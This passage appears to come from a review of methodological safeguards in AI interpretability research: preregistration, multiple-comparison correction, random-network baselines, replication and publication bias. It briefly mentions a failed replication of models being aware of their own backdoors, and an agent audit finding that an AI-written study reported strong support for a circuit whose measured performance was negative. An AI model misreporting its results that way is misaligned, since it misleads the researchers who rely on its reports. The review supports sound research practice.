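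Anthropic recorded emotion probe readings from Claude Mythos Preview just before it answered 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. The company subtracted the readings for plain factual questions and compared the results with a baseline of messages from mildly distressed users. The probes indicated less sadness for the questions about the model than for the users' messages, which was not true of most earlier models.

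This could mean that the new model represents its own circumstances less negatively, or that it represents users' distress more negatively. To find out which, Anthropic added a set of demanding tasks. In other models, the "joy" reading was notably higher for these tasks than for questions about the model, but in Mythos Preview the two were nearly equal, which supports the first explanation. Rewording 90 of the questions more positively hardly changed the readings, which is some evidence that the probes don't just detect cheerful or gloomy wording. The correlation between the readings and a language model's ratings of the emotion in the answers was only 0.18 to 0.46. A baseline that predicts the readings from the question alone would show more directly than these comparisons how much the probes add.

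### Safeguards with a short record

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. This prevents them from trying many analyses and reporting the most favourable one. That is a real risk in circuit research, where Mahale found that published software allows thousands of ways to search for the same circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends preregistration, but its precedents come from psychology and the social sciences. The closest case in circuit research is informal. Researchers guessed the causal scrubbing score for induction heads in advance, and the guess was roughly right, so it exposed no error.

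Correcting for multiple comparisons refuted an assumption in brain imaging, but its known uses in interpretability are more modest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a constructed example in which many components of a random network's activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05. Its authors deliberately left out the correction and expect that it would remove these results.

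*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* corrected its p-values for multiple tests using Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. At a low steering strength, the 95% confidence intervals for both directions excluded zero, but the corrected p-values were 0.0549, so the paper does not count the effect as significant. The effect may still be real, since stronger steering clearly worked.

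Blinded rating is better known for supporting claims than for refuting them. In Bricken and colleagues' study, blinding made it unlikely that the rater was biased towards SAE features over neurons, but it couldn't show whether training had produced those features.

Tests on held-out data have caught errors mainly when researchers chose inputs that differed from the training data and that a shortcut would get wrong. Truth probes failed on negated statements, and the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained failed on new names. A random split doesn't reveal that a probe has memorized labels for words, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because most words in the test set also occur in the training set.

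Independent replication has caught more errors than the table suggests, because researchers often replicate a result as part of a study with another purpose. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the code for Guided Backpropagation this way, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that amnesic probing failed its own control for two properties. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed.

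A failed replication can be hard to interpret if the new experiment also changes the model. *Interim Research Report* could not reproduce an earlier finding that models are aware of their own backdoors, and suggests that either the original result was due to chance or the model it used, Gemma 3, was too small. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to verify the original result before extending it. This is the plan in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which then turns to a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and to differently structured prompts.

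AI agents can now do some of this work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that re-runs interpretability studies by other AI agents. In one study of name completion, the agent found that the write-up reported strong support for a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. In another, a correlation reported as 0.66 came out as 0.72 in all three evaluation runs. Many re-runs failed for practical reasons, such as missing software packages. *Mechanist* (2026) tests an AI system on reproducing 16 recent papers, and part of the system's score depends on whether it includes appropriate controls. These results show that agents can find errors in AI-written studies, but such a test is easier to arrange than overturning a published claim.

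### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general framework for many of these safeguards. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network that a researcher estimates from limited data. The researcher has to specify which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

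L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) over all questions q

where D measures the difference between two answers. For a circuit, the allowed explanations are subsets of the model's components, and the usual question is what the model outputs when everything else is ablated. For a linear probe, they are linear classifiers, and the error is the share of wrong labels.

To test whether a result depends on training, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on B random networks and calculates

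p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04.

In this test, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better at part-of-speech tagging than the same layers in random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after random processing.

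A third experiment, on a small Pythia model, kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variance using the embeddings alone and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the last layer they were clearly better than the random ones. This supports the claim that the model's layers learned something about geography. But without the random comparison, a researcher could have credited those layers with everything the probe found.

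The random-network test can't identify which of several successful explanations is correct. Suppose a network's input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets everything outside the proposed circuit to zero, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all reproduce the output. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair but doesn't decide between A and B.

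A different intervention shows that the correct circuit includes both A and B. When the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A. If no such experiment is available, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. SAEs may have a similar problem. Lin and Liu cite experiments in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which suggests there may be no single correct list of features.

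The argument for a general theory, rather than better methods alone, is that many of the fixes for these failures, such as random baselines and limits on what a probe can learn, are already statistical, and that treating them as such would help researchers apply them consistently. The framework requires researchers to report which questions they chose, but it doesn't stop them from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation. It isn't meant for exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses.

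The compute required depends on the method. Training probes on 20 random networks takes little, but training 20 SAEs as large as those in Korznikov et al. would take about ten days on one GPU.

Parts of the framework have already proved useful. Tests on random networks exposed several of the errors in the table, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-no feature can satisfy CCS, which means different explanations can fit equally well. There is less evidence for the recommendation to report a statistical range of explanations instead of a single one.

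### Checks that go unreported

Claims probably fail less often than published checks suggest, because confirming a claim is seldom enough for a paper. Suppose researchers test 100 claims and 10 fail. If they publish all 10 failures but only 9 of the 90 successes, over 50% of the published checks will be failures, compared with 10% of all the checks.

Lan and colleagues report that replications, negative results and small follow-up experiments are often scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never find them. For example, a reader commenting on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reported replicating the result with AI-written code. The reader also added a control that removed what two steering directions had in common, to isolate the effect of each. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could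 collect and discuss such results.

Errors that researchers catch in their own work are also mostly missing from the record, because a claim that fails a control may never be published. This makes checks look less useful than they are.

Checks that are easier to run also get more chances to catch errors. If researchers run an easy check 200 times and catch 10 errors, and run a harder one 5 times and catch 2, the easy check has caught more errors but has a lower success rate (5%, compared with 40%). Nobody has published how many times the checks in the table were run, so their success rates are unknown.

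The choice of model introduces a similar bias. At least six of the studies behind the results on patching and circuits used the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, a public model that needs little compute. According to *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, some important safety research is never repeated on the newest models, although Second Look Research has started a fellowship for replications. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the activations of the commercial models described in system cards, which is why the UK team had to test Anthropic's steering method on GLM-5.
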